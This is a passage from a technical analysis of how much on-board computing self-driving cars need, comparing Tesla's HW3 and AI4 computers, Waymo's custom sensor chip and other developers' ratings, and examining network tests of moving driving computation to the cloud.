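| HW3, effective: 28 GB/s | 107 ms | 1.4 GB | 1.8 s |
| HW3, specified: 68 GB/s | 44 ms | 3.4 GB | 0.75 s |
| AI4: 224 GB/s | 13 ms | 11.2 GB | 0.23 s |

At 50 km/h, a car travels 25 metres in 1.8 seconds and about three metres in 0.23 seconds. An actual HW3 could still run the model nine times a second if the model wrote no text. The calculation implies that v14 Lite, the distilled model, can read at most an eighth as many bytes per cycle as the original to run at the same rate, if memory is the limit on both computers. Tesla can achieve this by using fewer parameters, storing each in fewer bits or reading them fewer times per cycle.

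The arithmetic may also explain why HW3 could work for years as a driver-assistance computer despite the fault. To keep its arithmetic units fully busy, a 72-TOPS chip must do about 1,060 operations per byte fetched at 68 gigabytes per second, or about 2,570 at 28 gigabytes per second. The image networks that were standard in 2019 can come close to these ratios because they apply the same parameters at thousands of positions in an image. A network that generates its output piece by piece does only about two operations per byte at eight bits per parameter, so it leaves nearly all of HW3's TOPS unused during generation.

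### A faulty part or too small a computer

Until December, Tesla had said HW3 failed because driving needed more computing than expected. Musk has since also blamed the chip itself, which he says never performed as specified. WinFuture points out that this may matter in court, because courts can treat a hardware defect differently from a misjudgement of how much computing the software would need. The distinction also matters for sizing, because a company can forecast the need correctly and still fall short if the chip it installs is faulty.

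The fault is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Even without it, HW3 would have had less than a third of AI4's memory bandwidth, and no customer's car has yet driven unsupervised on AI4. Tesla would also have had to fit v14 into 30 per cent of the bytes per cycle, which is easier than fitting it into an eighth but still a severe cut. The retrofit also includes new cameras, so Tesla evidently considers more than the memory inadequate.

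Musk's admission that HW3 cannot drive unsupervised is more credible than his account of the supplier's fault. The admission exposes Tesla to claims from its customers, so the company has little reason to invent it. His account of the fault shifts some of the blame away from Tesla, which has released no measurements to support it. Anyone able to run their own code on an HW3 board could check the figure by timing the chip as it copies a large block of memory.

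If the admission is right, Tesla's engineers could not fit driverless operation into 144 TOPS and some 56 gigabytes per second across two chips, even after years of work and with data from millions of cars. That conclusion applies to Tesla's cameras and networks. Mobileye's claim that 176 TOPS, only slightly more than HW3 has on paper, would be enough for privately owned autonomous cars could still be true of a different system. For instance, a lidar measures distances that a camera-only car has to compute.

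The more general problem is that the software changed after Tesla had settled on the hardware. HW3 had plenty of arithmetic capacity for the networks of its day, but later networks needed more bandwidth, which more TOPS in 2019 would not have provided.

### Two things called AI4.5

AI4's successors are harder to follow because the name "AI4.5" refers to two different products. Electrek reported that in January 2026 Tesla began fitting a revised computer to the Model Y cars it builds in Fremont, California. Electrek calls this computer AI4.5, and it appears to have three chips instead of two. Tesla never formally announced it.

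The other AI4.5 is a chip that Tesla planned for 2027. Musk introduced it on the April call as "AI4.1" or "AI4+", with 32 gigabytes of memory per chip instead of 16 and about 10 per cent more computing power and bandwidth. Later reports call it AI4.5.

| Computer or chip | Main features | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI4 (HW4) | two chips, 16 GB each | in production since 2023 |
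| "AI4.5", first use | apparently three chips | in some Model Y cars since January 2026 |
| "AI4.5", second use (also AI4+) | 32 GB per chip, later 24 GB | reportedly cancelled |
| AI5 | about ten times AI4's computing power | volume production planned for the second quarter of 2027 |

The Information's *Tesla Cancels AI Chip for Vehicles* reports that Tesla has scrapped the planned chip, citing two people familiar with the matter. Tesla has not confirmed the report. *Tesla Scraps AI4.5 Self-Driving Chip as Memory Squeeze Bites* (Faisal, 2026) relays from the report that Tesla had switched the design to LPDDR5X, a low-power memory used in phones, to save energy, and that the chip then could not move data fast enough. The memory type alone can't be the reason, because Thor also uses LPDDR5X to reach its 273 gigabytes per second. The speed also depends on how many data lines connect the memory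 to the chip.

On 22 November, about ten days before the report, Musk had written that Tesla was cutting the planned memory from 32 to 24 gigabytes per chip because memory had become very expensive and it was "hard to use 32GB anyway, given memory bandwidth constraints". The formula supports his point about bandwidth. With 10 per cent more bandwidth than AI4, or about 246 gigabytes per second, the chip would need 130 milliseconds to read 32 gigabytes once, so it could run a model of that size fewer than eight times a second. Reading 24 gigabytes would take 97 milliseconds, just fast enough for ten cycles a second. The extra eight gigabytes would therefore have been of little use for a single large driving model, though they could have held data that the car doesn't read in every cycle, such as a second model for another task.

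AI5 could remove the bottleneck, but Tesla intends it for its Optimus robots and for data centres. 凤凰网科技's *特斯拉2026年股东大会* (2026), a Chinese summary of the shareholder meeting, puts AI5's computing power an order of magnitude above AI4's. According to Faisal, the current versions of AI5 and its successor AI6 draw enough power to shorten a car's range, and Tesla's engineers are considering simpler versions for vehicles that would use less power.

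### The claim that AI4 is enough

In the autumn of 2026 an HW3 owner asked Musk whether to wait for a car with AI5. Musk replied that cars would stay on AI4 and that this was "enough to solve superhuman driving". He has a sales reason to say so, since buyers who expect a better computer soon will delay buying a car. His record of predicting dates is also poor. Electrek's *Elon Musk pushes unsupervised FSD for consumer Teslas — again* (2026) lists promises of full autonomy by 2018, a million robotaxis by 2020 and unsupervised driving by June 2025. In April 2026 Musk guessed that customers' cars would drive unsupervised in the fourth quarter. By October Elluswamy's estimate was around the second quarter of 2027.

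Tesla's claim that the computer is powerful enough is hard to refute, because a missed date may only mean that the software is late. Tesla can explain any delay by pointing to the next version. A successful driverless service would confirm the claim for the conditions in which the service runs. HW3 owners waited about six years before Tesla concluded that their computer was not powerful enough.

Electrek asked in April why Tesla would plan an AI4+ if AI4 was enough. The planned upgrade is only weak evidence that AI4 falls short, since a 10 per cent gain would not fix a badly undersized computer, and manufacturers often move to newer memory for supply reasons. The reported cancellation doesn't settle whether AI4 is enough either. A company confident in AI4 could drop the upgrade, but The Information attributes the decision to a technical failure, and Tesla is still looking for a way to put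 a stronger chip into its cars.

Musk's best technical argument is that the software on AI4 now runs about ten times as efficiently as in early 2025 and has not reached the hardware's limit. He told shareholders this, according to *特斯拉股东会实录* (2026), a record of the meeting by the Chinese news agency 财联社, but he didn't define efficiency. Gains of that order are believable, since Li and colleagues made a driving model run four times as fast on an unchanged Thor. But efficiency has to improve faster than the models grow, which did not happen on HW3.

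### Driverless Teslas in Texas

Tesla's driverless taxis provide better evidence than its forecasts. By April 2026 Tesla was carrying passengers without a safety driver in Austin, Dallas and Houston. The cars ran variants of FSD v14.3, which is closely related to the software in customers' AI4 cars. That month Musk hoped the service would be in about a dozen states by the end of the year. At the December meeting he said that the Cybercab, a two-seat taxi without a steering wheel or pedals, was operating in several Texas cities and that Las Vegas and Arizona were next.

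A car with nobody in the driver's seat has to rely on its on-board computer to handle whatever happens, so AI4 is enough for some driverless operation, though only under narrow conditions. Tesla opens a city only after checking it, and Musk named complex intersections, bad road markings and weather as reasons to expand area by area. In April he said that a very large rollout would be wrong while Tesla knew of software improvements that would make the cars safer.

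The size of the service is unclear, but Musk gave some idea of it when he described a dozen or more Tesla taxis queuing in a left-turn lane in Austin behind a bus that a Waymo car had hit. The Teslas kept waiting even though the bus was not going to move. He said that wider deployment is often held up by this kind of behaviour, such as hesitating at railway crossings or waiting at a light that never changes, rather than by safety. A larger model might handle these cases better, but so might the same model with better training, so outsiders cannot tell whether the computer is the limiting factor.

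Tesla's safety statements are not crash data either. Elluswamy told investors in April that there had been "zero incidents" and that the company's filings with NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, showed the same. He was answering a shareholder question that referred to recent incident filings, so he was presumably counting only trips without a safety driver. In December Musk made the narrower claim that, as far as Tesla knew, the taxi service had not injured anyone.

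How much an injury-free record shows about safety depends on how far the fleet has driven. If a fleet has driven a given number of miles without an injury, the true rate could still be as high as three divided by that number, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. After a million miles, that allows up to three injuries per million miles. Deaths on American roads run at a little over one per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need roughly 250 million driverless miles without a death to show that its death rate is no higher. Tesla's customers had driven close to 10 billion miles with FSD by April, but they were supervising it, so those miles can't count towards that total.

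Some of the driverless Model Ys may carry the revised computer of January 2026, which has three chips instead of two. If so, their record is not evidence of how well the two-chip cars can drive unsupervised. Every customer's AI4 car still needs a supervising driver. Tesla says that version 15 handles safety-critical situations 25 times as well as its predecessor, but does not explain how it measured this. Musk says he is 99 per cent confident of unsupervised driving around the world in 2027, subject to government approval.

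### Both chips driving, and no spare

Whether AI4 is enough also depends on how many of its chips the driving software uses. If each chip runs a complete copy, either can take over from the other, but the software has to fit within 16 gigabytes of memory and 224 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. If Tesla spreads one larger model across both chips, the model can use 32 gigabytes and up to 448 gigabytes per second, less whatever is lost in exchanging data between the chips. However, if one chip fails, the other can't run that model alone.

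This is a reasonable trade-off in a supervised car, where the driver is the backup. A driverless car could fall back on a small safe-stop model if it fits on one chip and is already running when the other chip fails. The model must also detect enough of its surroundings to choose where to stop, which may take more than a few seconds on a motorway.

A failure is more serious in a Cybercab because passengers have no controls with which to take over. Musk gave this as a reason for caution in selling the car to private owners, who will need a safe way to free it if it gets stuck. Tesla might use the third chip that Electrek reported in the revised Model Y computer as a spare or to run a larger model. When Musk told the HW3 owner that AI4 was enough, he didn't say whether he meant one chip or two.

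## Evidence from cars on the road: Waymo and other developers

Waymo runs about 4,000 cars with nobody in the driver's seat, so their on-board computers are evidently powerful enough for the places where they drive. In August 2026 the cars operated in 11 American cities, according to SiliconANGLE's *Waymo details the custom chip in its autonomous driving system* (2026). The Next Web's *Waymo built its own robotaxi chip and published its supplier list* reports roughly 500,000 paid trips a week, or about 18 a day for each car. Waymo's staff can advise a car remotely, but the on-board computer does the driving.

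Waymo's *From the road* (2026) covers more than 220 million driverless miles to the end of March 2026. The company reports 94 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas, and 82 per cent fewer with any injury. The Next Web points out that these figures all come from Waymo and that no outside body has audited them. Waymo's driverless record is still far longer than Tesla's.

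### Which computers drove those miles

The computer that Waymo described in August 2026 drove very few of the 220 million miles. It belongs to the company's sixth-generation system, which started driverless operation in February 2026. Waymo (2026) wrote in its announcement of the change that its cars had already driven nearly 200 million driverless miles. In August, most of the fleet still consisted of Jaguar I-Pace cars, which have older generations of the system, according to La Rocco's German news report *Robotaxis*. Older computers therefore drove about nine-tenths of the 220 million miles before the new one went into driverless service, and probably most of the rest.

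Waymo has published much less about the older computers. In its August account, Waymo says it has increased raw computing power twentyfold in eight years, which is about 45 per cent a year, or a doubling every 22 months. The company doesn't give the starting or final figure in TOPS or any other unit, so the ratio can't be converted into an absolute amount of computing power.

The baseline may be the computer in Waymo's Chrysler minivans, which used Intel chips according to Fortune (2017). Those minivans began carrying the public without a driver in the suburbs of Phoenix in 2020. If their computer is the baseline, about a twentieth of today's computing power was enough to drive without a human on wide, sunny streets with little traffic.

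The growth since then doesn't show that driving needs twenty times as much computing. Waymo has expanded into dense city centres, freeways and places with hard winters, each of which may need more computing. It has also used computing to save money on other parts. The new system has fewer than half as many cameras as its predecessor, and Waymo moved more of the processing into its own chips instead of spreading it across several components.

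### Two halves that share the work

Waymo's computer has two halves that normally run as one unit, and each backs up the other. Waymo compares them to two independent engines. The car's own liquid cooling system cools the computer, so it can run at full speed in a Phoenix summer without noisy fans or much loss of luggage space.

As with Tesla's two chips, how much computing power remains after a fault depends on how the halves divide the work. Waymo writes that they run "full parallel workloads", which could mean that each half does the whole job or that each runs different programs at full load. If each does the whole job, normal driving needs only half the total computing power. If they split the programs, the working half has to drop some of them, and the car might drive more slowly or use smaller models until it has stopped somewhere safe. Waymo doesn't say which it does, or whether a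 car with one working half finishes its trip.

### From first pixel to embedding

The best-documented part of the computer is a chip that prepares the sensor data. According to ServeTheHome's live notes on Waymo's conference talk, the chip measures 208 square millimetres, is made in TSMC's five-nanometre process, and has a power limit below 75 watts. It reaches 160 INT8 TOPS and has 64 megabytes of on-chip memory. Waymo designed the neural-network section, which it calls carTPU, and the image-processing and compression circuits. Other companies designed the two GPUs and the memory controllers.

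The chip's job is to turn raw sensor data into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that describe what the sensors have picked up in a form that later networks can use. For camera images it works through these steps:

1. It stores the raw data in the memory chips beside it, checks for sensor errors and makes smaller greyscale copies that help to line up images.
2. It rebuilds full colour, because each point on a camera sensor records only one colour. Waymo wrote its own method for this, since standard ones can leave jagged edges and false colours.
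3. It removes noise, which gives cleaner pictures at night but adds some delay.
4. It compresses each picture at several sizes and writes the results to memory.
5. It cuts out the regions that the networks need, each at a suitable scale, and adjusts their brightness.

The compression and cutting make sense given the amount of data. The system has 13 cameras, and Waymo describes its new image sensor as having 17 megapixels. If all 13 use that sensor and run at 30 frames per second, which Waymo hasn't confirmed, they produce 6.6 billion pixels per second, almost twice as many as the 14 eight-megapixel cameras in the earlier calculation. At three bytes per pixel, the stream is about 20 gigabytes per second, and each additional time it is written to memory and read back adds 40 gigabytes per second of memory traffic.

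At 40 per cent of its peak, one chip does 64 trillion operations per second, or fewer than 10,000 for each pixel, compared with the 100,000 assumed in the earlier calculation. A network on this chip therefore can't apply 100,000 operations to every pixel of every full-resolution frame, but it can process a distant traffic light in fine detail and the sky at a lower resolution.

Lidar and radar data take another route. The chip's GPUs convert the raw echoes into distances, speeds and directions, mostly with Fourier transforms, which separate a signal into its frequencies. Some of the data goes straight to the main computer over Ethernet so that it doesn't compete for memory bandwidth.

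The neural-network section then runs one network for camera images, one for radar and one that fuses the results. The camera and radar networks run in parallel as far as possible. The fusion network has the strictest time limit, and its output goes to the planning system.

### Small batches and fixed schedules

A data-centre GPU gets much of its speed from processing inputs in large batches, but a car can't wait for a large batch to accumulate. With a single input, a typical network layer multiplies a large table of parameters by one column of numbers, which leaves hardware designed to multiply tables by tables partly idle. Waymo designed its arithmetic units for multiplication by a single column, and their grouping can change to suit the shape of each layer.

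Waymo also keeps as much data as it can on the chip. Each processing element has two megabytes of its own memory. ServeTheHome lists 16 such elements and two cores, which would give the stated 64 megabytes if each core has 16 elements. Software prepares the whole network in advance and divides it into pieces that fit. Filling all 64 megabytes from outside would take about a quarter of a millisecond at 273 gigabytes per second, compared with 11 milliseconds for the three-gigabyte model in the earlier example. A large language model doesn't fit this scheme because its parameters would have to stream in from outside for every token.

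Timing on Waymo's chip is also fixed in advance. The chip doesn't predict which data it will need next, as ordinary processors do, so it loses no time to wrong predictions. Each instruction runs for roughly a thousand clock cycles on data of a fixed size, with no branches, so the software that prepares the program can work out beforehand when each step will end. This addresses the problem that Lin and colleagues found on their test bench, where one task met its deadline on average but took seven times as long in the slowest cases. Fixed data sizes probably waste some work, since the program has to allow for a crowded junction even on an empty road.

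Waymo hasn't stated how long its system takes to get from first pixel to embedding, so nobody can compare that time with the 296 milliseconds that Saito and colleagues measured in Sony Honda's car. Waymo says only that the whole system makes decisions "within milliseconds" and that it has lowered the delay from pixels to actuation.

### 160 TOPS or more than 1,000

At the conference, Waymo rated the chip at 160 INT8 TOPS. In a blog post that month, it wrote that "these ASICs alone" deliver over 1,000 TOPS. An ASIC is a chip designed for one kind of job, and the ASIC here is the sensor-fusion processor. AutoTechInsight's *Waymo unveils 5-nm ASIC for autonomous driving system* assigns the larger figure to a single chip, while TechRepublic's *Alphabet’s Waymo Unveils Custom Silicon to Power Its Next-Gen Robotaxis* (2026) treats it as the total for all the ASICs in the car. SiliconANGLE says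 the car has two.

Two chips at 160 TOPS each provide 320 TOPS, and exceeding 1,000 would take seven. Seven chips could draw up to 525 watts for the sensor data alone. A single chip that delivered 1,000 TOPS within 75 watts would provide about 13 TOPS per watt, more than four times the figure for NVIDIA's Thor development kit.

A different way of counting could close the gap. Rating the chip with four-bit numbers might double its figure, and skipping zeros might double it again, which would bring two chips to 1,280. NVIDIA's highest rating for Thor relies on both. But ServeTheHome's notes list only eight-bit and 16-bit figures for Waymo's chip and say that Waymo prefers higher precision. The reporter may also have noted the rating for only part of the chip, as seems to have happened in 2019, when MIT Technology Review gave 36 TOPS for a Tesla chip that Tesla rates at 72. But even if the full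 rating of Waymo's chip were twice the reported 160, two chips would reach only 640. The total may also include other custom chips, since Waymo says it is developing several.

Waymo has published nothing that confirms any of this, so the two figures remain unreconciled. The 160 figure is more useful because it comes with a number format and refers to one chip, but it could be wrong. ServeTheHome's reporter was typing during a fast talk and warned of "quite a few misses". The same notes give the chip's external memory bandwidth as 273 gigabytes per second in one place and 160 in another.

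Even the larger figure covers only the preparation of sensor data and some of the networks. It excludes the CPUs, GPUs and other accelerators that do the rest of the car's computing. The Next Web criticises a Bloomberg report that put Waymo level with NVIDIA's latest driving systems, because the report compared one component with complete computers.

### A fast path and a slow one

Waymo divides perception between two networks that run at different speeds. The fast one, the sensor fusion encoder, combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and outputs objects and their positions. The slow one, a vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini, uses camera images to interpret unusual scenes. Both feed the decoder that does prediction and planning.

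Stopping distances show why a car needs the fast path. Suppose a child steps out from behind a parked van 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. Firm braking takes 12 metres, so the car has three metres, or about 0.2 seconds, to notice the child and start to brake. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, used a similar case to explain that "milliseconds really matter" (Understanding AI, *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*). Accuracy matters too, and lidar helps by measuring the distance directly.

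Waymo's example for the slow path is a burning vehicle on the road ahead. The lane beside it may be free, so a system that looks only for open space would drive past. The vision-language model can recognise the fire and prompt the car to turn round or choose another route. If the fire is visible from 140 metres, there are ten seconds to decide before a car at 50 km/h reaches it. Understanding the scene also matters more than reacting within a tenth of a second when a police officer is directing traffic by hand.

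Waymo says that vision-language models are too slow for real-time control and poor at judging space on their own. EMMA, an earlier Waymo model built on Gemini, planned a path directly from camera images. According to Understanding AI, Waymo's researchers reported that it reasoned poorly about space and needed too much computing for use on the road. A model that writes its reasoning token by token also takes an unpredictable time to answer, because its answers vary in length.

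The division greatly reduces the computing a car needs. The three-gigabyte model in the bench calculations took 191 milliseconds on Thor to read an image and write 16 tokens. Thor can't run it ten times a second, but running it once a second would take 19 per cent of the chip's time. A developer who runs the large model less often can therefore use a larger one. Waymo hasn't disclosed the size of its vision-language model or how often it runs, so the actual reduction is unknown.

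The separate layer that checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws adds to the car's computing work and has a tight deadline. Detailed maps reduce the work because they already show where the lanes and kerbs should be. Waymo says this lets its computer devote more processing to what has changed, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign.

Other developers may be moving towards the same division. Understanding AI argues that Waymo's system without the sensor fusion encoder would closely resemble those of Tesla and Wayve, a British developer that trains one large network for the whole driving task. Wayve's diagram also contains a "safety expert sub-system", which might do a similar job to Waymo's fast path, though Wayve has published little about it.

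### What Waymo hasn't disclosed

The largest gap is the main computer, for which Waymo has not published total TOPS, power draw or memory size. Waymo's August supplier list includes NVIDIA and AMD, but Waymo doesn't name the chips it buys from them.

A new agreement with AMD adds little to what is known about Waymo's on-board computer. On 2 December 2026 the companies announced that Waymo would use AMD's embedded x86 processors, which belong to the family of general-purpose chips found in most PCs. The processors will support perception, planning and real-time control, according to *Waymo taps AMD chips for autonomous driving compute* (Mitchell, 2026). La Rocco reports that the companies have not disclosed the models, the quantities or a date, and that the chips' exact role remains open, though they could handle CPU tasks such as moving data and keeping logs. The new processors may raise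 the computer's capacity without changing its TOPS rating, because TOPS ratings usually count only neural-network arithmetic.

The arithmetic that TOPS measures is only part of the computing that driving takes. According to AMD's website, Kodiak, which makes self-driving trucks, uses AMD's EPYC server processors to plan the truck's path, work out its position and prepare the sensor data. A truck with a high TOPS rating could still plan its path too slowly if its CPUs were weak.

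### Other developers' computers

Tensor, which wants to sell self-driving cars to private owners, advertises the largest figure, 8,000 TOPS. The car also has 17-megapixel cameras and five lidars, according to Arm, which designs the processor cores it uses. One of the lidars sends out 25.6 million beams a second. Arm calls the car "Level 4-capable" but doesn't give its driverless mileage, its power draw or the number format behind the 8,000 TOPS. If Tensor counts four-bit numbers and skipped zeros, as NVIDIA does for Thor's top rating, the eight-bit figure without skipped zeros would be about 2,000 TOPS.

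A Level 4 controller from Lenovo, which uses NVIDIA's Thor, has a similarly ambiguous rating of "over 2,000 TOPS". The figure could refer to two chips rated on eight-bit arithmetic, or to one chip rated on four-bit arithmetic with zeros skipped.

The table sets these computers beside the ones from earlier sections. A dash means that no figure is available.

| Computer | Date | Peak rating | Power | Sensors | Drives without supervision? |
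|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, sixth generation (sensor-fusion chips only) | 2026 | 160 TOPS per chip (INT8); "over 1,000" in all (no format) | under 75 W per chip | 13 cameras, 4 lidars, 6 radars | yes, in paid service |
| Tesla HW3 | 2019 | 144 TOPS | 72 W | cameras | no |
| Tesla AI4 | 2023 | – | – | cameras | in some taxis in Texas; not in customers' cars |
| NVIDIA, two Orin chips | current | about 508 TOPS | – | – | sold for up to Level 3 |
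| NVIDIA, two Thor chips | current | 2,000 TOPS (INT8) | up to 700 W (development kits) | reference design: 14 cameras, 9 radars, 1 lidar, 12 ultrasonic | sold for up to Level 4 |
| Lenovo controller with Thor | – | over 2,000 TOPS (no format) | – | – | sold for Level 4 |
| Mobileye | 2022 | 176 TOPS (no format) | – | – | the company's claim for private cars |
| Tensor | – | 8,000 TOPS (no format) | – | 17-megapixel cameras, 5 lidars | the seller's claim |

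The power figures are as hard to compare as the ratings. Waymo's chip delivers about two TOPS per watt, the same as Tesla's HW3 board from 2019, although Waymo's chip is made in a much newer process. But 75 watts is an upper limit for Waymo's chip, and it also covers two GPUs, image processing and compression. One Waymo chip, which doesn't plan the drive, may draw as much power as Tesla's whole board.

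### Do more TOPS go with more autonomy?

At first sight, cars that need less human supervision have more computing power. Tesla's HW3, which drives under supervision, has 144 TOPS. NVIDIA offers about 508 TOPS for Level 3 and 2,000 for Level 4, and Waymo's driverless cars have over 1,000 TOPS for their sensor data alone. Mobileye's system, at 176 TOPS, is the exception.

Most of the pattern comes from NVIDIA's product labels, however, and a carmaker can use a computer labeled Level 4 in a car that needs constant supervision. Only two systems in the table, Waymo's and Tesla's AI4, are known to be used in a passenger service without human drivers, and neither company has published a rating for the whole computer. HW3 has a complete rating but doesn't drive unsupervised. The link between TOPS and demonstrated autonomy therefore can't be calculated from these figures.

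Comparisons within one company are more informative because much else stays the same. Tesla's AI4 computer drives some taxis in Texas without a supervisor, while customers with AI4 have to watch the road. If the taxis have the same two-chip version as customers' cars, which Tesla hasn't confirmed, the difference comes from the software, the choice of streets and how much risk the company accepts. Waymo's older and newer computers both drive without supervision, although they differ in power. At both companies, the level of autonomy seems to depend on more than the size of the computer.

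Better figures might still show a link, but that wouldn't prove that computing power makes a car more autonomous. Developers who aim for driverless operation tend to buy larger computers from the start. They install a second computer as a backup and add more sensors, which produce more data. A taxi that makes 18 paid trips a day can also earn back the price of an expensive computer faster than a private car can.

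Small driver-assistance systems can do without the second computer because the driver takes over if the main one fails. For example, comma.ai sells an add-on device for existing cars that steers and controls speed under the driver's supervision. According to a reader's comment below Understanding AI's article, a separate safety processor checks the device's commands before they reach the car, so the main computer can be built to ordinary consumer-electronics standards.

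### Why a working fleet can't give the minimum

The total computing capacity on board a Waymo car is an upper limit on what driverless taxis need with Waymo's sensors, maps and software in the cities it serves. They might need much less. Waymo has good reasons to install more capacity than today's software uses, since it plans to run the same computer for years and to add new cities and larger models. Outside observers also can't tell how much of the capacity is in use.

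The limit doesn't apply to other designs either. A car without lidar or detailed maps has more to work out as it drives, so it may need more computing than Waymo's cars for the same trip. A shuttle on one fixed route at low speed could need less.

Tesla concluded that its software could not drive unsupervised on the HW3 computer, so HW3 gives a lower limit on the computing needed. This limit also applies to only one design, and more efficient software could reduce it.

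Driving errors alone don't show that a car lacks computing power. The Next Web reports that Waymo issued its sixth recall after its taxis drove into freeway construction zones 13 times. The company suspended its freeway service in May 2026 and restored it in July. A slow computer could cause such errors by detecting barriers too late, but so could planning software that responds to them incorrectly, which a faster computer would not fix.

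To find the minimum computing power needed to drive safely, a developer would have to start with a system that drives safely and reduce its computing power step by step. At each step, the developer would need to shrink and retrain the models for the smaller computer, because a large model running too slowly would make the requirement look too high. It would then measure how often the car crashes or gets stuck. Most of this could be done in closed-loop simulation, where Waymo already tests smaller models distilled from large ones. The result would be a curve of risk against computing power for one set of roads. The developer and its regulators would have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

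## Network tests and energy models: what changes if computation moves off the car

A car could use a smaller computer if a data centre did part of the work. Data centres have faster chips than cars and can share them among many vehicles, whereas a private car is parked for about 95 per cent of the day with its computer idle. But each driving decision would then depend on a mobile network that is often but not always fast enough.

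The amount of data is one obstacle. The 14 eight-megapixel cameras in the earlier calculation produce ten gigabytes, or 80 gigabits, per second. 5G operators aim to give nearly every user an upload speed of at least 50 megabits per second, according to *Managing Bandwidth* (2024), a paper in favour of cloud-assisted driving. At that rate, the car would have to shrink its data by a factor of 1,600 or leave most of it out. Distance matters much less, since a signal in optical fibre travels 100 kilometres in half a millisecond.

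### Three test drives

Schafhalter, Kalra and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Cloud Computing to Make Autonomous Vehicles Safer*, measured the network without any driving model. They took a laptop and a 5G hotspot along a route in San Francisco where driverless taxis already ran. The laptop sent 33 kilobytes to a Google server 30 times a second, which is roughly the data rate of compressed high-definition video from one camera. The server returned short replies, half of which arrived within 68 milliseconds. One in ten took more than 336 milliseconds, and one in a hundred took more than three seconds.

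*Directives for Function Offloading in 5G Networks* (Dettinger, Weiß and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in Germany in which a car sent images to a small object detector in two data centres while driving an 8.8-kilometre route. The network operator had reserved at least 100 megabits per second for the test. The median transmission time was 150 to 170 milliseconds to Frankfurt and 240 to 310 milliseconds to Mannheim. Processing on modest servers added about 150 and 250 milliseconds respectively, and the slowest results took around three seconds. The connection never dropped, but the route had no tunnels.

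The Frankfurt data centre was faster although it was almost twice as far away, probably because it has a better internet connection. Using LTE, the older 4G technology, made little difference to the median times. Dettinger and colleagues conclude that the cloud suits only functions that can wait more than 150 milliseconds. Faster servers would shorten the processing, but transmission alone took about 150 milliseconds.

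*TURBO* (Schafhalter, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a car can benefit from the cloud without depending on it. A human did all the driving while the car ran a small object detector for each of three cameras and sent some of the images to larger, more accurate detectors on an H100, a data-centre GPU, 600 miles away. The software used the remote results if they arrived within 150 milliseconds and the local results otherwise.

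The team drove for two hours on freeways and neighbourhood streets. In a five-minute stretch with good reception, 88 per cent of requests came back successfully and average detection accuracy rose by 4.1 percentage points. Simulations with better network conditions had shown gains of up to 15.6 points. Over the whole drive, the upload rate ranged from 0.8 megabits per second at the 5th percentile to 56 at the 95th. Network round trips took 60 milliseconds at the 5th percentile and hundreds of milliseconds at the 95th. The researchers suspect that their antenna was partly responsible for the poor connection, and the distance to the server added to the delay.

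### Adding up the delay

The time a car waits for an answer from the cloud has three main parts:

total delay = image size ÷ upload rate + inference time + network round trip

This example assumes the car sends one 223-kilobyte (1.8-megabit) image, the average size in the German test. A mid-sized detector from the *TURBO* tests needs 45 milliseconds on an H100, including image preparation, compared with 548 on Orin. The table applies the formula to a good 5G connection and to the fast and slow ends of the connection speeds in the test drive.

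| | Good 5G: 50 Mbit/s | Test drive, fast: 56 Mbit/s | Test drive, slow: 0.8 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload | 36 ms | 32 ms | 2,228 ms |
| Inference | 45 ms | 45 ms | 45 ms |
| Network round trip | 20 ms | 60 ms | at least 60 ms |
| Total | 101 ms | 137 ms | at least 2,333 ms |

On a good connection, the cloud returns a result more than five times as fast as the car's own chip could. At 50 km/h, the car travels 1.4 metres while waiting for that result, compared with 32 metres on a slow connection. A faster GPU would hardly shorten the delay on the slow connection, because inference accounts for only 2 per cent of it.

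The example covers detection for one camera. If all 14 cameras sent an image of that size, the upload would take half a second even at 50 megabits per second. The *TURBO* software therefore compresses images heavily, to 19 kilobytes in one recorded case, and gives the available bandwidth to the cameras that benefit most. During the good five minutes, the right-hand camera never got a better model.

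### Why the slowest replies matter most

A car that plans ten times a second makes 600 plans a minute. With the delays from San Francisco, about six of them would arrive more than three seconds late. Late replies tend to cluster, for instance where coverage is poor, so the car could go several seconds without a new plan, and at 50 km/h it covers 42 metres in three seconds.

Schafhalter and colleagues (2023) simulated a car approaching a motorcycle stopped behind a traffic jam. At 79 km/h, fast access to the larger detector in the cloud was critical for avoiding a crash. At 65 km/h with a three-second delay, a car that relied only on the cloud did worse than one that used only its own smaller detector. Running both detectors, with a deadline for the cloud's response, was safest.

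That arrangement improves accuracy but saves little hardware, because the on-board computer still has to drive safely whenever the network fails. If the on-board computer were replaced with a cheaper backup that could only stop the car, a network failure would stop every car in the area at once.

In *Can the Cloud Drive?*, Parsa, Han and Choi (2026) calculated the trade-off for New York City. Their example is a large vision-language-action model that would need 3,000 TOPS if it ran entirely in the car.

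| What the car sends | Upload per car | Computing left in the car |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed sensor data | 100 Mbit/s | 5 TOPS |
| Features extracted from the images | 25 Mbit/s | 550 TOPS |
| A compact summary of the scene | 3 Mbit/s | 2,900 TOPS |

A car therefore cannot have both a small computer and a small upload. In the calculation, a 5G cell can serve only about two active cars if they send compressed sensor data, or nine if they send features.

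Parsa and colleagues allow one late answer in 100,000, or about one every three hours at ten decisions a second. With a deadline of 100 milliseconds, the large model fails in all 432 combinations of network, fleet size, usage and type of upload for 2026, including those with a future 6G network, because inference alone takes about 150 milliseconds on a current data-centre GPU. Memory bandwidth is again the main limit. With a deadline of 300 milliseconds, 293 combinations pass, but only if the car has its own system that can react within 100 milliseconds.

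Real networks would probably be slower than the calculation assumes. It assumes that 5G transmission adds about ten milliseconds on average before congestion, while the median in San Francisco was 68 milliseconds. However, smaller number formats and models that don't generate their output piece by piece could bring inference below 100 milliseconds sooner.

The cost of off-board computing is less of an obstacle. Parsa and colleagues put the hardware for running the large model in the car at $8,500 per car per year, and shared GPUs cost less wherever the network is adequate. Mobile data can cost more than the computing. At the cheapest American consumer price in *Managing Bandwidth*, uploading at 50 megabits per second costs $16.88 an hour, while renting an H100 costs $2.49 an hour. A fleet operator would presumably negotiate a lower price for data.

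### What runs off-board in service

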